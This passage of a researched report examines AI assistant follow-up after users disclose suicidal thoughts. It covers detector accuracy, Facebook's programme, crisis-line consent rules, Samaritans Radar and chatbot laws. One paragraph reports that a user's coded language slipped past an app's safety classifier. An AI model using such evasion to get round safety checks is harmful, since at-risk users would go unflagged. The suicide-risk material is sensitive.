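All four message groups would get the same number of messages, so any difference between the groups with even intervals and those with lengthening intervals would have to come from the timing. Everyone could use the assistant as much as they liked and would get the usual help in a crisis.

The researchers should record how often participants open the app without a notification, because opening it after a message is partly a response to the message. They should also ask participants how often they see or call other people, how lonely they feel, and whether they have tried and failed to use the assistant less. They should keep asking these questions for at least three months after the last message, since some of the harm might appear only when the messages stop.

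A trial with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in average loneliness (a fifth of a standard deviation) between any two groups. A trial measuring suicide attempts would need far more people. But severe dependence is rare. If 0.15% of participants were heavily attached, as OpenAI estimated for all its users, a trial of 2,000 would include only three such people. The share may well be higher after a crisis, but a company would still have to look for severe cases after launch and be ready to stop the messages.

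If people who got fading messages and a pointer used the assistant no more than those who got nothing, and saw their friends at least as often, the dependence objection would be much weaker. If all four message groups became more dependent, neither remedy would be enough. The pointer might also help people who have someone to call but make the others lonelier. Before the study begins, the researchers should therefore ask participants how many people they could turn to, and plan to report the results for isolated users separately.

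## Whether an assistant can tell who is at risk

Before a company can follow up with Ruth, its software has to recognize that she is at risk. This was easy on Monday because she wrote that she had been thinking about killing herself. Other people hint at suicidal thoughts, joke about them or write them into a short story. Current systems seem to recognize explicit statements fairly well and hints less well. Predicting who will go on to attempt suicide is much harder, and even doctors with full medical records can't do it reliably.

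### Why most alarms can be wrong

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk, and it depends on how common the risk is as well as on the detector.

Suppose an assistant has one million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk. (This is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.) Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500. The right-hand column shows the results if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%. These error rates are illustrative and don't describe any company's system.

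| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk, flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People at risk, missed | 150 | 150 |
| Other people, flagged | 9,985 | 999 |
| All alarms | 11,335 | 2,349 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 12% | 57% |

The first detector is right about 99% of users, but seven out of eight of its alarms are false because so few users are at risk. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The first detector would raise about 10 million alarms a week among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

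Engineers can usually reduce wrong flags by making a detector stricter, but it then misses more people at risk. The improvement in the right-hand column would be hard to achieve without that tradeoff.

A detector that checks each conversation separately has to be even more accurate. If it wrongly flags 1% of conversations and its errors are independent, someone who has two conversations a day has about a 13% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a week. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so a crime novelist might be flagged every few days while most people never are.

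### What recent tests found

Some of the best evidence from real conversations concerns Ash, an AI app for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's assessments. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI model used to audit the app had flagged all six, along with five conversations that contained neither. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Because there were only six cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

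Ash's users also bring up these subjects more often than most people do. If the same model made errors at the same rates in a group where only 0.15% were at risk, about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

The app's live safety classifier did worse than the auditing model. Across 20,000 conversations, it missed 80 cases that the auditing model flagged and clinicians confirmed. It caught 456 of the other flagged conversations, and even if all of those were genuine, it missed 15% of the genuine cases. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, so an assistant can respond well to a disclosure that a separate classifier misses. But if the company used only the classifier to decide who gets a follow-up message, the people in those 80 conversations wouldn't get one.

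One user explained a private code to Ash, in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colors for how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the message. Persistent memory could help in such cases, because an assistant that remembered the explanation might understand the message.

A company also needs to know how serious the danger is, since a passing wish to be dead and a plan for tonight call for different responses. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested how well systems judge severity, using 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels, from a general mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. The researchers scored each system with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1.

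OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to screen text, scored 0.86 at separating posts in the two more severe levels from those in the two less severe ones. A tool that called every post severe would have scored 0.79, because about 65% of the posts belonged in the upper two levels. When it had to use all four levels, the moderation tool averaged 0.395, largely because it put too many posts in the most severe level. Language models did better, at 0.562, when their instructions defined each level as a clinician would. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote those instructions, so the improvement may partly reflect agreement with one person's judgement.

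Every system had the most trouble telling passive thoughts, such as wishing not to exist, from active thoughts with some sign of preparation. Ruth's message on Monday is close to that boundary. In this scheme, someone just below it needs a conversation, a safety plan and a scheduled follow-up, while someone just above it needs a prompt professional evaluation. A tool that exaggerates severity could treat Ruth as an emergency.

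People may also express suicidal thoughts without mentioning death. Saltz and Leibowicz give the examples of someone who feels like a burden on society or disconnected from other people. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight widely used models on 1,308 cases of this kind, and the models struggled to recognize them. Those models are now old, and a language model wrote the test cases, which counted as suicidal if two annotators agreed. The test therefore measures whether models interpret invented people as the annotators did, and it can't show how many real people an assistant would miss.

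A model may not acknowledge even an explicit disclosure. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* reports that in Judd and colleagues' role-plays with therapists, the model named the danger in about 85% of first replies to a disclosure of past self-injury, but in only 27% of first replies to a disclosure of past suicidal thoughts. The model may have detected the danger more often than it mentioned it, but the person writing couldn't have known that.

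### Predicting what someone will do

Even a detector that recognized every suicidal thought would not show who was going to act on one. Marks's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* cites a survey which estimated that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it. If the 1,350 people correctly flagged in the example attempted suicide at the same rate as those who seriously considered it, roughly 190 would make an attempt within a year and 1,160 would not. The number of attempts might be higher, because people who write about a plan are probably in more danger than people who have only considered suicide.

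Researchers have tried to improve prediction with machine learning. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies, most of which used health records. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the algorithms flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm. Only 6% to 17% of the people they flagged did so. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a typical algorithm would be correct for one in 1,000 of the people it flagged. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

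What Ruth wrote on Monday may be more informative than a diagnosis from three years ago, so an algorithm that used her conversations might beat these results. Researchers would have to link conversations to hospital and death records to find out. The tests of Ash and of the Reddit posts measured only whether software agreed with clinicians about a text.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets clinical standards, advises clinicians not to use risk scales, or categories such as low and high risk, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment after self-harm. In 2025 NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this advice to all mental health practitioners and called fixed risk categories "unacceptable". The main worry is that a low rating gives false reassurance. Of the patients who die by suicide while in contact with mental health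 services, 80% were rated at low or no risk at their last contact.

The ratings could still be useful despite that statistic. If clinicians rated 95% of all patients as low risk, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, four times their share of patients. But the statistic does show that withholding help from everyone with a low rating would be dangerous.

NHS England has a better argument, which is that suicidal impulses change quickly. Many people who act on them had no plan or intention to do so minutes earlier. A risk score from Monday night could be out of date by Tuesday morning, which is another reason for a safety note to record what Ruth wrote and leave out any rating of her risk.

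Some researchers think the guidance goes too far. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, point out that NICE's evidence review included only two studies, neither of which tested whether using a risk tool changes what happens to patients. The committee relied mainly on its own experience. Fazel has helped develop tools of this kind, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the criticism of the review seems fair. By contrast, an American guideline for veterans and service members treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care.

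Seyedsalehi and Fazel also oppose using prediction tools before researchers have validated them and studied their effects. So neither side would support an AI company using an untested score to decide that a user who mentions suicide needs no help. The assistant should ask about it and offer support whatever the score, which could at most help decide whether to do more.

### Facebook's detection programme

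Facebook began using software to find suicidal users in 2017, years before AI assistants had persistent memory. Before that, it relied on people to report posts that worried them. Its engineers first tried searching for phrases associated with suicide, but this flagged too many people who were exaggerating, such as those who said they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves.

*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how engineers taught the software to distinguish exaggeration from danger by training it on posts that users had reported but Facebook's reviewers had judged harmless. The software also used the time of day and the comments under a post. A comment such as "Tell me where you are" suggested a more urgent danger than "Call anytime".

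Facebook's software sent posts that suggested a risk of suicide to a trained reviewer, who could show the person sources of support. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could ask local authorities to visit the person (a "wellness check" in the US). Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports more than 100 wellness checks in about a month. A year later, the software was prompting about ten contacts with emergency responders a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018).

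Facebook engineers published a technical description of the company's methods (Facebook, 2018), and employees discussed the ethical trade-offs in a journal article, *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018). But the technical description gives no sensitivity or positive predictive value, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the visits were justified.

Facebook often couldn't tell either. A spokeswoman told Marks that the company usually didn't learn how a wellness check ended, because first responders keep that confidential. Marks also objected that Facebook had trained the software on users' reports and reviewers' decisions, so it may have learned to predict what worries other people. Such predictions could be good enough for deciding whom to ask "Are you OK?", but they are a poor basis for sending the police.

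The known mistakes include both false alarms and missed cases. Advisory Board (2019) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation of four police reports. In one, police made a woman go to hospital although she denied having suicidal thoughts. A user named Raimundo told The Ringer (2017) that police had visited her after an acquaintance reported some song lyrics she had posted. When she later posted that she really did feel suicidal, and a friend reported it, nobody from Facebook contacted her. Facebook asked for her profile address to check her story, but she didn't want the reporter to share it. Other users reported both of Raimundo's posts, so detection software didn't cause the mistakes in her case.

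Two public health experts, Ian Barnett and John Torous, argued that Facebook should follow the rules of clinical research, including informed consent and outside review, when it screens posts for suicide risk. Torous doubted that the average user knew about the screening, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Facebook answered that people in danger need help fast, and promised to be more transparent. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention*, defended the programme and called the demand to regulate it like medicine "misguided and alarmist". He has a point that waiting for a perfect system could lead to more deaths, but only if the imperfect one saves lives, which a count of police visits doesn't measure.

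Meta, formerly Facebook, still runs the programme. It says in *Suicide prevention* that wellness checks have saved lives, but gives no error rates there. Now that it plans similar referrals for conversations with Meta AI, it could ask police forces to report on a sample of visits, with personal details removed, and then publish how many were justified.

### How accurate an alarm must be

The same detector can be accurate enough to justify one action and much too inaccurate to justify another. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are correct, *B* the average benefit of an action to someone at risk, and *H* the average harm to someone flagged by mistake. The action does more good than harm if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*).

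If a message helps a person at risk nine times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake, more than 10% of the alarms must be correct for messaging to do more good than harm. The first detector in the example just meets that threshold, with 12%. If the harm is as large as the benefit, more than half must be correct, and only the second detector is accurate enough. If the message doesn't help people at risk, no detector is accurate enough. This is a serious problem for Wednesday's message, because nobody knows whether it would help.

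If an act is cheap and helpful, the accuracy needed to justify it can be very low. According to *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, safety planning and follow-up calls can be cost-effective in American primary care even if only 1% of flagged patients are correctly flagged, provided the prediction method meets modest standards of sensitivity and specificity. For a course of therapy, 2% must be correctly flagged. These estimates assume that the help works, and a message from an app would surprise people more than a call from their own doctor's office.

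A false alarm does the least harm when the assistant responds only with a kind sentence in an open conversation. If it asks the student with too much homework whether they mean it, the student can say no and carry on. A detector whose alarms are usually wrong is still good enough for this, though the harm grows if the assistant asks every week or refuses to help with the homework.

Asking also makes the next decision more accurate. Facebook's software had only the post to judge, whereas an assistant can ask the person what they meant. Suppose it asks everyone the first detector flags whether they are thinking about suicide. If 90% of those flagged by mistake say no, and 90% of those at risk say yes, about 2,200 alarms remain and 55% of them are correct. That is nearly as good as the second detector, although it misses another 135 people who are at risk but deny it. These rates are invented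 too, and NHS England warns clinicians not to simply accept such denials. A denial could be a reason not to alert anyone else, but the assistant should still offer support.

A message outside the conversation can do more harm, because other people may see it. If Ruth shares a phone or leaves hers on the kitchen table, a notification about Monday night could reveal to her family something she has told nobody. For someone with a controlling partner, that could be dangerous even if the assistant was right about the risk. If it was wrong, the person also has to explain a crisis that never happened. The company could reduce this harm by leaving the subject out of the notification and showing it only after the user unlocks the app.

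A mistaken alert to Ruth's sister is harder to undo. It could frighten her badly, and she might keep watching Ruth for signs of danger long after learning of the mistake. Human review, which OpenAI requires before it sends a Trusted Contact alert, should prevent many of these errors. In the audit of Ash, two clinicians agreed on 97% of the conversations they both assessed. But the first detector would raise 10 million alarms a week among ChatGPT's users, and reviewing each for five minutes would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI would have to set a much stricter threshold for alerts than for a kind sentence, and would miss more people as a result.

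Calling the police can do the most harm. In 2018, American police shot and killed John Albers, a high school student, after a caller reported that he had threatened to kill himself during a video chat. Marks uses this and similar cases to show what can happen when officers respond to a report about someone's state of mind, although no detection software was involved. A police visit can also end in forced admission to hospital, which can be traumatic and, Marks argues, may increase the risk of suicide. But the suicide rate around hospital stays is also high partly because many patients are already very ill.

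A police visit could still save someone who has already begun an attempt and can't or won't call for help. The company should therefore reserve it for clear evidence that a life is in immediate danger, and have a trained person read the conversation first. Ruth's message on Monday would not meet that standard, because she mentioned no plan and had just thanked the assistant for a crisis line's number.

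## Consent, privacy and the law

Ruth's message on Monday gave the company no grounds to call the police, but it could have asked whether she wanted to hear from someone later in the week. Counselors at the 988 crisis line have to ask suicidal callers this question.

### How 988 gets permission to call back

The 988 Lifeline had recommended since 2012 that its local centers offer follow-up. It made this a requirement after the launch of the 988 number brought more funding, according to its *Crisis Center Guidance* (2012, updated February 2023). Counselors must now offer follow-up to anyone who confirms having had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours, and the person can decline. People can get help without giving a name or any other identifying detail, under the Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025).

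In the suggested script, the counselor expresses concern and asks, "Is it OK if we call you back to see how you are doing?" A spoken yes is enough if the counselor writes it down. The sample consent form also records the best days and times to call. For voicemail and for anyone else who answers, the person can choose no message, a name and number only, or a detailed message. Ruth could therefore accept a call without her family learning what it was about.

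Centers must offer two follow-up conversations. The first call should come 24 to 72 hours after the original contact, so Wednesday afternoon would be about right for Ruth. If the person doesn't answer a planned call, the center tries at least three times, including at least once on a different day. During the call, the counselor asks about suicidal thoughts, goes through the safety plan and offers help finding other services.

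The guidance also says that before people agree to the calls, counselors should explain when the calls will end, that a different person may call, and what information that person will have. It advises against e-mail because of privacy and because a counselor can't properly assess someone's safety by e-mail.

It is unclear how well centers follow these rules. Draper cites a 2024 survey in which nearly 22% of 988 callers in 31 states received follow-up. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because many callers aren't suicidal and some decline follow-up. Draper also points out that the federal government didn't require states to provide follow-up or report on it when it gave them $175 million for 988 in 2023.

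### When 988 acts without permission

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) requires counselors to send emergency services without a person's consent if the person has already begun a suicide attempt, or is at imminent risk and won't or can't do anything to stay safe. Sending them without consent is a last resort, after the counselor has tried to calm the situation and agree on something less invasive.

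Imminent risk means a person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a supplement to the policy, gives the example of someone who wants to die, intends to do it and has the means. Ruth had written only about wanting to die, so a counselor would have needed to ask her more.

A supervisor must be available at all hours to advise on these decisions, and must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The center must also check that the responders reached the person. Facebook, by contrast, usually didn't learn how its wellness checks ended.

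Even if an AI company adopted all these safeguards, reviewers who only read the conversation would be at a disadvantage compared with a 988 counselor, who can ask a frightened person to put the pills in another room and wait while they do it.

### A helpline that mostly waits

Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in the United Kingdom and Ireland, mostly leaves it to callers to make contact. According to its *Contact a Samaritan*, the phones don't show volunteers the caller's number, so a volunteer who is worried about someone can't ring them back. Volunteers also don't give advice, because they regard callers as the experts on their own lives.

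But Samaritans does sometimes call first. In its privacy statement, last updated in November 2025, the charity says it may offer to call someone back or agree on a support plan that includes calls. It also occasionally calls people at the request of the police or a missing persons organization, and destroys the details afterwards. Partner organizations can refer a patient who has consented, and Samaritans then tries up to three times to reach the patient.

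Samaritans keeps e-mails and online chats for 30 days after a person's last contact, then deletes them automatically. OpenAI has not published a comparable limit for its safety summaries.

Samaritans has different rules from 988 on breaking confidentiality. It may call an ambulance if a caller seems incapable of making rational decisions, and may contact other services if a child or vulnerable adult is at risk of harm. It does not list an adult's intention to die as a reason in itself. A 988 counselor who couldn't persuade a lucid caller to stay safe would have to send help, while a Samaritans volunteer might stay on the line and listen.

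Samaritans also restricts calls from anyone who makes 100 calls or spends 20 hours talking to volunteers within 30 days, and asks them to discuss a support plan. The charity says it does this to keep volunteers free for other callers, but an assistant that checks in on people could use a similar threshold to look for dependence.

### What people would agree to

Some patients in *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt* welcomed follow-up calls as they would a friend's, while others found them intrusive. One patient said the extra calls "kind of oppressed me" because their doctor was already calling. Another was ashamed of the attempt and wanted to forget it. Some thought three months of calls wasn't long enough.

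No single call schedule would suit everyone interviewed, and one interviewee suggested agreeing on the number and times of calls with each person. All 41 interviewees had attempted suicide, but only 13 had taken part in the program. The rest were responding to a description of it, so some might have felt differently about a real call.

In *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt*, people who helped design follow-up texts liked the idea of a phone call first, to show that a real person was behind the messages. An AI company couldn't offer that unless it hired people or worked with a crisis line.

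Unannounced contact can also come at a bad moment. Staff on a trial described in *Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol* phoned participants without warning to check on their safety. They recalled reaching people at the office and a primary school teacher during the working day. Their script began by asking whether the person had time to talk and was somewhere private. An AI assistant that follows up by notification can't check either before the message appears on the user's screen.

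### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans tried a much more intrusive way of finding people in distress on October 29, 2014, when it launched Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter users. Once someone signed up, the app scanned tweets from everyone they followed for phrases such as "I hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it e-mailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) announced the app as a way to give people "a second chance" to notice a friend's distress.

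Samaritans did not ask the people who wrote the tweets for consent or tell them about the alerts. It argued that the tweets were public and that subscribers could have seen them anyway. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) explains why many people objected. Someone with a few dozen followers who tweets at 3 a.m. can reasonably expect almost nobody to notice, but Radar would point the tweet out to any follower who had subscribed.

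That follower could be a stalker or a bully who signed up to learn when their target was most vulnerable. People with mental health problems also said they would have to censor themselves on a site where they had found support.

At first, only organizations could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets. After complaints, individuals could ask too, but they had to know that Radar existed. EDRi, a European digital rights group, pointed out that the only other way for them to avoid it was to make all their tweets private.

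Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after the launch, and apologized a week later. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued its verdict on Radar in December 2014. Public anger had already forced Radar offline six weeks earlier. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the regulator's letter, which the blog's author obtained through a freedom of information request.

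Samaritans had said it was not a data controller (the body legally responsible for how and why personal data is used). The ICO disagreed. The charity had set up and promoted the app, and had stored users' IDs, the flagged tweets and a count of how often the software had flagged each person. Some of this was probably health information, which has extra legal protection.

The ICO also rejected the argument that public tweets raise no privacy issue. People don't expect a tweet to trigger an e-mail about their state of mind, and a warning from Samaritans carries more weight than the tweet itself. The regulator was also worried about false alarms, and cited media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. Samaritans had tested the app on many people, but most had some connection with the project.

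The letter concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. The blog's headline, that Radar "failed to comply", is a little stronger. The ICO had received no complaints showing that the app had harmed anyone.

Radar should have had consent from the people its alerts were about, but only the subscribers who received the alerts were given a choice. Trusted Contact requires agreement from both the user and the person who would be alerted. If a company instead picked a recipient for Ruth without her agreement, it would arguably be worse than Radar, because she wrote to the assistant in private.

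### What the law requires in late 2026

The table is based on summaries by lawyers and policy analysts. "No specific rule" means the chatbot law leaves the choice to the company, although other laws may apply.

| | Memory of a disclosure | Re-contact | Third-party alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
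| Oregon (from January 2027) | Permits it, but memory is part of the test for a "companion" | Permits it, but unprompted emotional questions are part of the same test | No specific rule, unless "additional intervention" includes alerts |
| Washington (from January 2027) | A separate health privacy law restricts it | Restricts messages that prompt minors to return for emotional support | No specific rule |
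| European Union | Usually requires explicit consent | Usually requires explicit consent | Usually requires explicit consent, with an exception for emergencies |
| China (since July 2026) | Permits it, but users can delete their chats | No specific rule, but companies must not induce dependence | Requires it when a life is in danger |

### American laws on companion chatbots

Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* reports that nearly a dozen American states have recently enacted laws requiring companies to detect signs of suicide or self-harm in conversations with "companion chatbots" and refer the user to a crisis service. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the same basic duty in New York. A company could meet this duty by giving Ruth the 988 number on Monday night, even if its chatbot had no memory of her on Tuesday.

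It is unclear whether these laws cover a general assistant like Ruth's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California and Washington define a companion by what it can do, including sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. That definition could cover assistants built mainly for other purposes, although some business and productivity tools are exempt. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company trying to build loyalty through a chatbot "may easily stray" into the regulated category.

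Anthropic has published a protocol for how Claude responds to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California requires companion chatbot operators to publish such a protocol, but Anthropic may have had other reasons.

Oregon's definition could discourage follow-up. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that remembered Monday's conversation and asked Ruth on Thursday how she was would be doing at least the first two. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to let the assistant bring up Monday's conversation.

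The company could reasonably answer that a safety check is not designed to simulate a relationship. Its answer would be stronger if Ruth had asked for the check-in, because the question would then be hard to call unsolicited.

Oregon also goes further than the other states once a user is in crisis. The company must have a plan for "additional intervention", based on clinical best practices, if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a referral. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define "additional intervention". It could mean asking about a safety plan or connecting the user with a person. It is also unclear whether a second disclosure in a new conversation counts as continuing. If it does, the company would need some memory of the first disclosure to comply.

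Washington's law matters most for unprompted messages, though only for minors. It bans manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a chatbot, including "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". If Ruth were 16, a notification saying "I'm here whenever you want to talk" might well break this rule. One that gave her a crisis line's number and suggested talking to a parent would be much less likely to break it.

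Oregon's rules for minors cover rewards that maximize engagement and messages that make users feel guilty for leaving. California has no rule on engagement. None of the three states' engagement rules protects adults, so they wouldn't stop a company from sending Ruth the kind of guilt-inducing messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

People can sue under all three laws. In California and Oregon, they can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company that sent the same unlawful message to thousands of teenagers in Oregon could therefore owe millions of dollars.

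Privacy law complicates the duty to detect. Hanson points out that a conclusion about someone's mental state can count as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act, even if software inferred it from hints. Hanson also argues that companies must retain sensitive data to identify people at risk. A safety memory covering several conversations does require this, but a company can check a single conversation, respond and then discard the result.

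### Health data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about mental health as especially sensitive, so a company generally can't use it unless a specific exception applies. The regulation has no special rule for suicidal chatbot users, and the most relevant exception for them is explicit consent. That consent has to be a clear statement, so a setting on by default wouldn't count. The person must also be able to refuse, and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

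This makes OpenAI's safety summaries awkward in Europe. Ruth can't turn them off, so OpenAI could hardly claim she had freely consented. It would need another legal basis, such as a national law that allows organizations to use health data to protect vulnerable people. The GDPR also generally gives people the right to a copy of their data, so a European user could ask to see a summary that ChatGPT doesn't show in its settings.

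Another exception allows a company to use health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might cover calling an ambulance for someone who stopped replying after describing an overdose. It would be hard to apply to Wednesday's message, because Ruth could read and answer a question on Monday night.

### China's compulsory emergency contact

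China has made third-party alerts a legal duty for human-like AI services. The rules took effect on July 15, 2026, and Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described them as an effort to curb emotional dependency on companion bots. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must have users provide a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If the service detects a danger to the user's life, such as suicidal intent, the company must intervene and promptly notify that contact.

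China's final rules require a service to generate calming content and encourage users to seek help if they show extreme emotions. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that an earlier draft also required companies to have human operators take over suicidal conversations. Latham & Watkins don't list that duty in the final rules. If it was dropped, a false alarm could reach a user's mother without anyone having read the conversation.

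The rules also require companies to let users copy and delete their chats, and forbid them from inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. A company could probably still send a check-in, but a nightly one that kept people talking would be risky. Fines are at most about $30,000, even when a violation has endangered someone's life and caused harm, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat.

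The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. Ruth's assistant would have been exempt while it planned her meals, but it might have lost that exemption if it began asking every evening how she felt. As in Oregon, following up with users could itself bring an assistant under the law.

### Asking before a crisis

In most of these places, a company's safest course is to get the user's permission, preferably before a crisis. Medicine has a precedent in the psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which someone with a mental illness sets out the treatment they would want in a crisis. When a 988 center reviews a decision to send emergency services, it checks whether the counselor asked about an advance directive.

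The interviews with patients who had attempted suicide also support asking early. Many disliked making a crisis plan in the hospital. One thought it was good to have a plan, "but not on the day we are in the hospital".

A company could put these questions to every adult when they open an account, and again a month later if they skipped them:

- If you mention suicide or self-harm, may the assistant keep a dated note, and for how long?
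- Should it bring the subject up in a later conversation, or wait for you to do so?
- May it message you in the following days? If so, how often, at what time, and what may appear on a locked screen?
- Is there someone it should alert, and how serious would the danger have to be?
- What should happen if you don't reply?

Each question needs its own answer, because people may welcome one kind of follow-up and dread another. Suppose Ruth agrees to let the assistant keep a note about her crisis that expires after three months. She wants it to ask about the crisis only after it has helped with whatever she came for. She accepts one message, sent in the afternoon, with a notification that says only "You have a new message". She doesn't name anyone to alert because she would rather tell her sister herself. If she doesn't reply, she wants to be left alone.

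When she writes about suicide on Monday night, the assistant gives her the crisis line number, reminds her of these choices and asks whether Wednesday afternoon still suits her. On Thursday, it helps with the letter to her landlord before asking how she has been.

If Ruth changes her mind, the choice is harder, but her latest answer should count, whether it is a yes or a no. One could argue that her calmer decision in January should prevail, since advance directives exist partly because illness can affect people's judgement. But an assistant isn't qualified to judge whether she has lost the ability to decide for herself, and if it messaged her after she had refused, she might not confide in it again. An immediate danger to her life is different, because 988 and Samaritans can both act without consent in some emergencies.

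An unanswered message from an AI assistant shouldn't count as an emergency, because people often ignore notifications. The 988 Lifeline, by contrast, tries calling three times because the person has agreed to a call at a particular time. Users who want more than a message could choose in advance to have a crisis line phone them if they don't reply.

### The people who never enroll

Under this design, the people most at risk may never sign up. Some won't expect to need it, and others will be ashamed or believe that nobody should bother with them. NPR's small test of Trusted Contact suggested that even an interested user might not find the settings.

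High enrollment could hide this problem. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million users are at risk. If 30% of all users enrolled but only 10% of those at risk did, the company could announce 300,000 enrollments and still miss 1,350 of the 1,500 people it most wanted to reach.

Many of Motto's patients had already refused treatment, and might have refused letters too if he had asked. The US Veterans Crisis Line avoided the problem by sending its cards unless people opted out.

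Radar was also an opt-out system, but it told other people about someone's distress. The veterans had contacted the crisis line themselves, and the cards were addressed to them. An opt-out is therefore much easier to defend for a single private message than for an alert to a relative. Even for a private message, an opt-out would still fit poorly with the GDPR, under which silence is not explicit consent.

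China's solution is to require every user to name a contact. This would cover people who would never have volunteered one, but some users may enter a false number or stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot.

A company could reach some of the others by asking again during the crisis, as 988 does. Ruth closed the app soon after getting the crisis line's number, so the question would have to be in the same reply as the number. A short question, such as "Would you like me to check in on Wednesday?", would let someone who had never opened the settings agree with one word.

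The company could also test when to ask by randomly assigning new users to get the questions at sign-up, after a month, or only when they mention suicide. It could then compare how many of the people its software later flagged in each group had agreed to some form of follow-up. It should also check whether one group mentioned suicide less often than the others, since being asked at sign-up might make some people decide never to bring it up.
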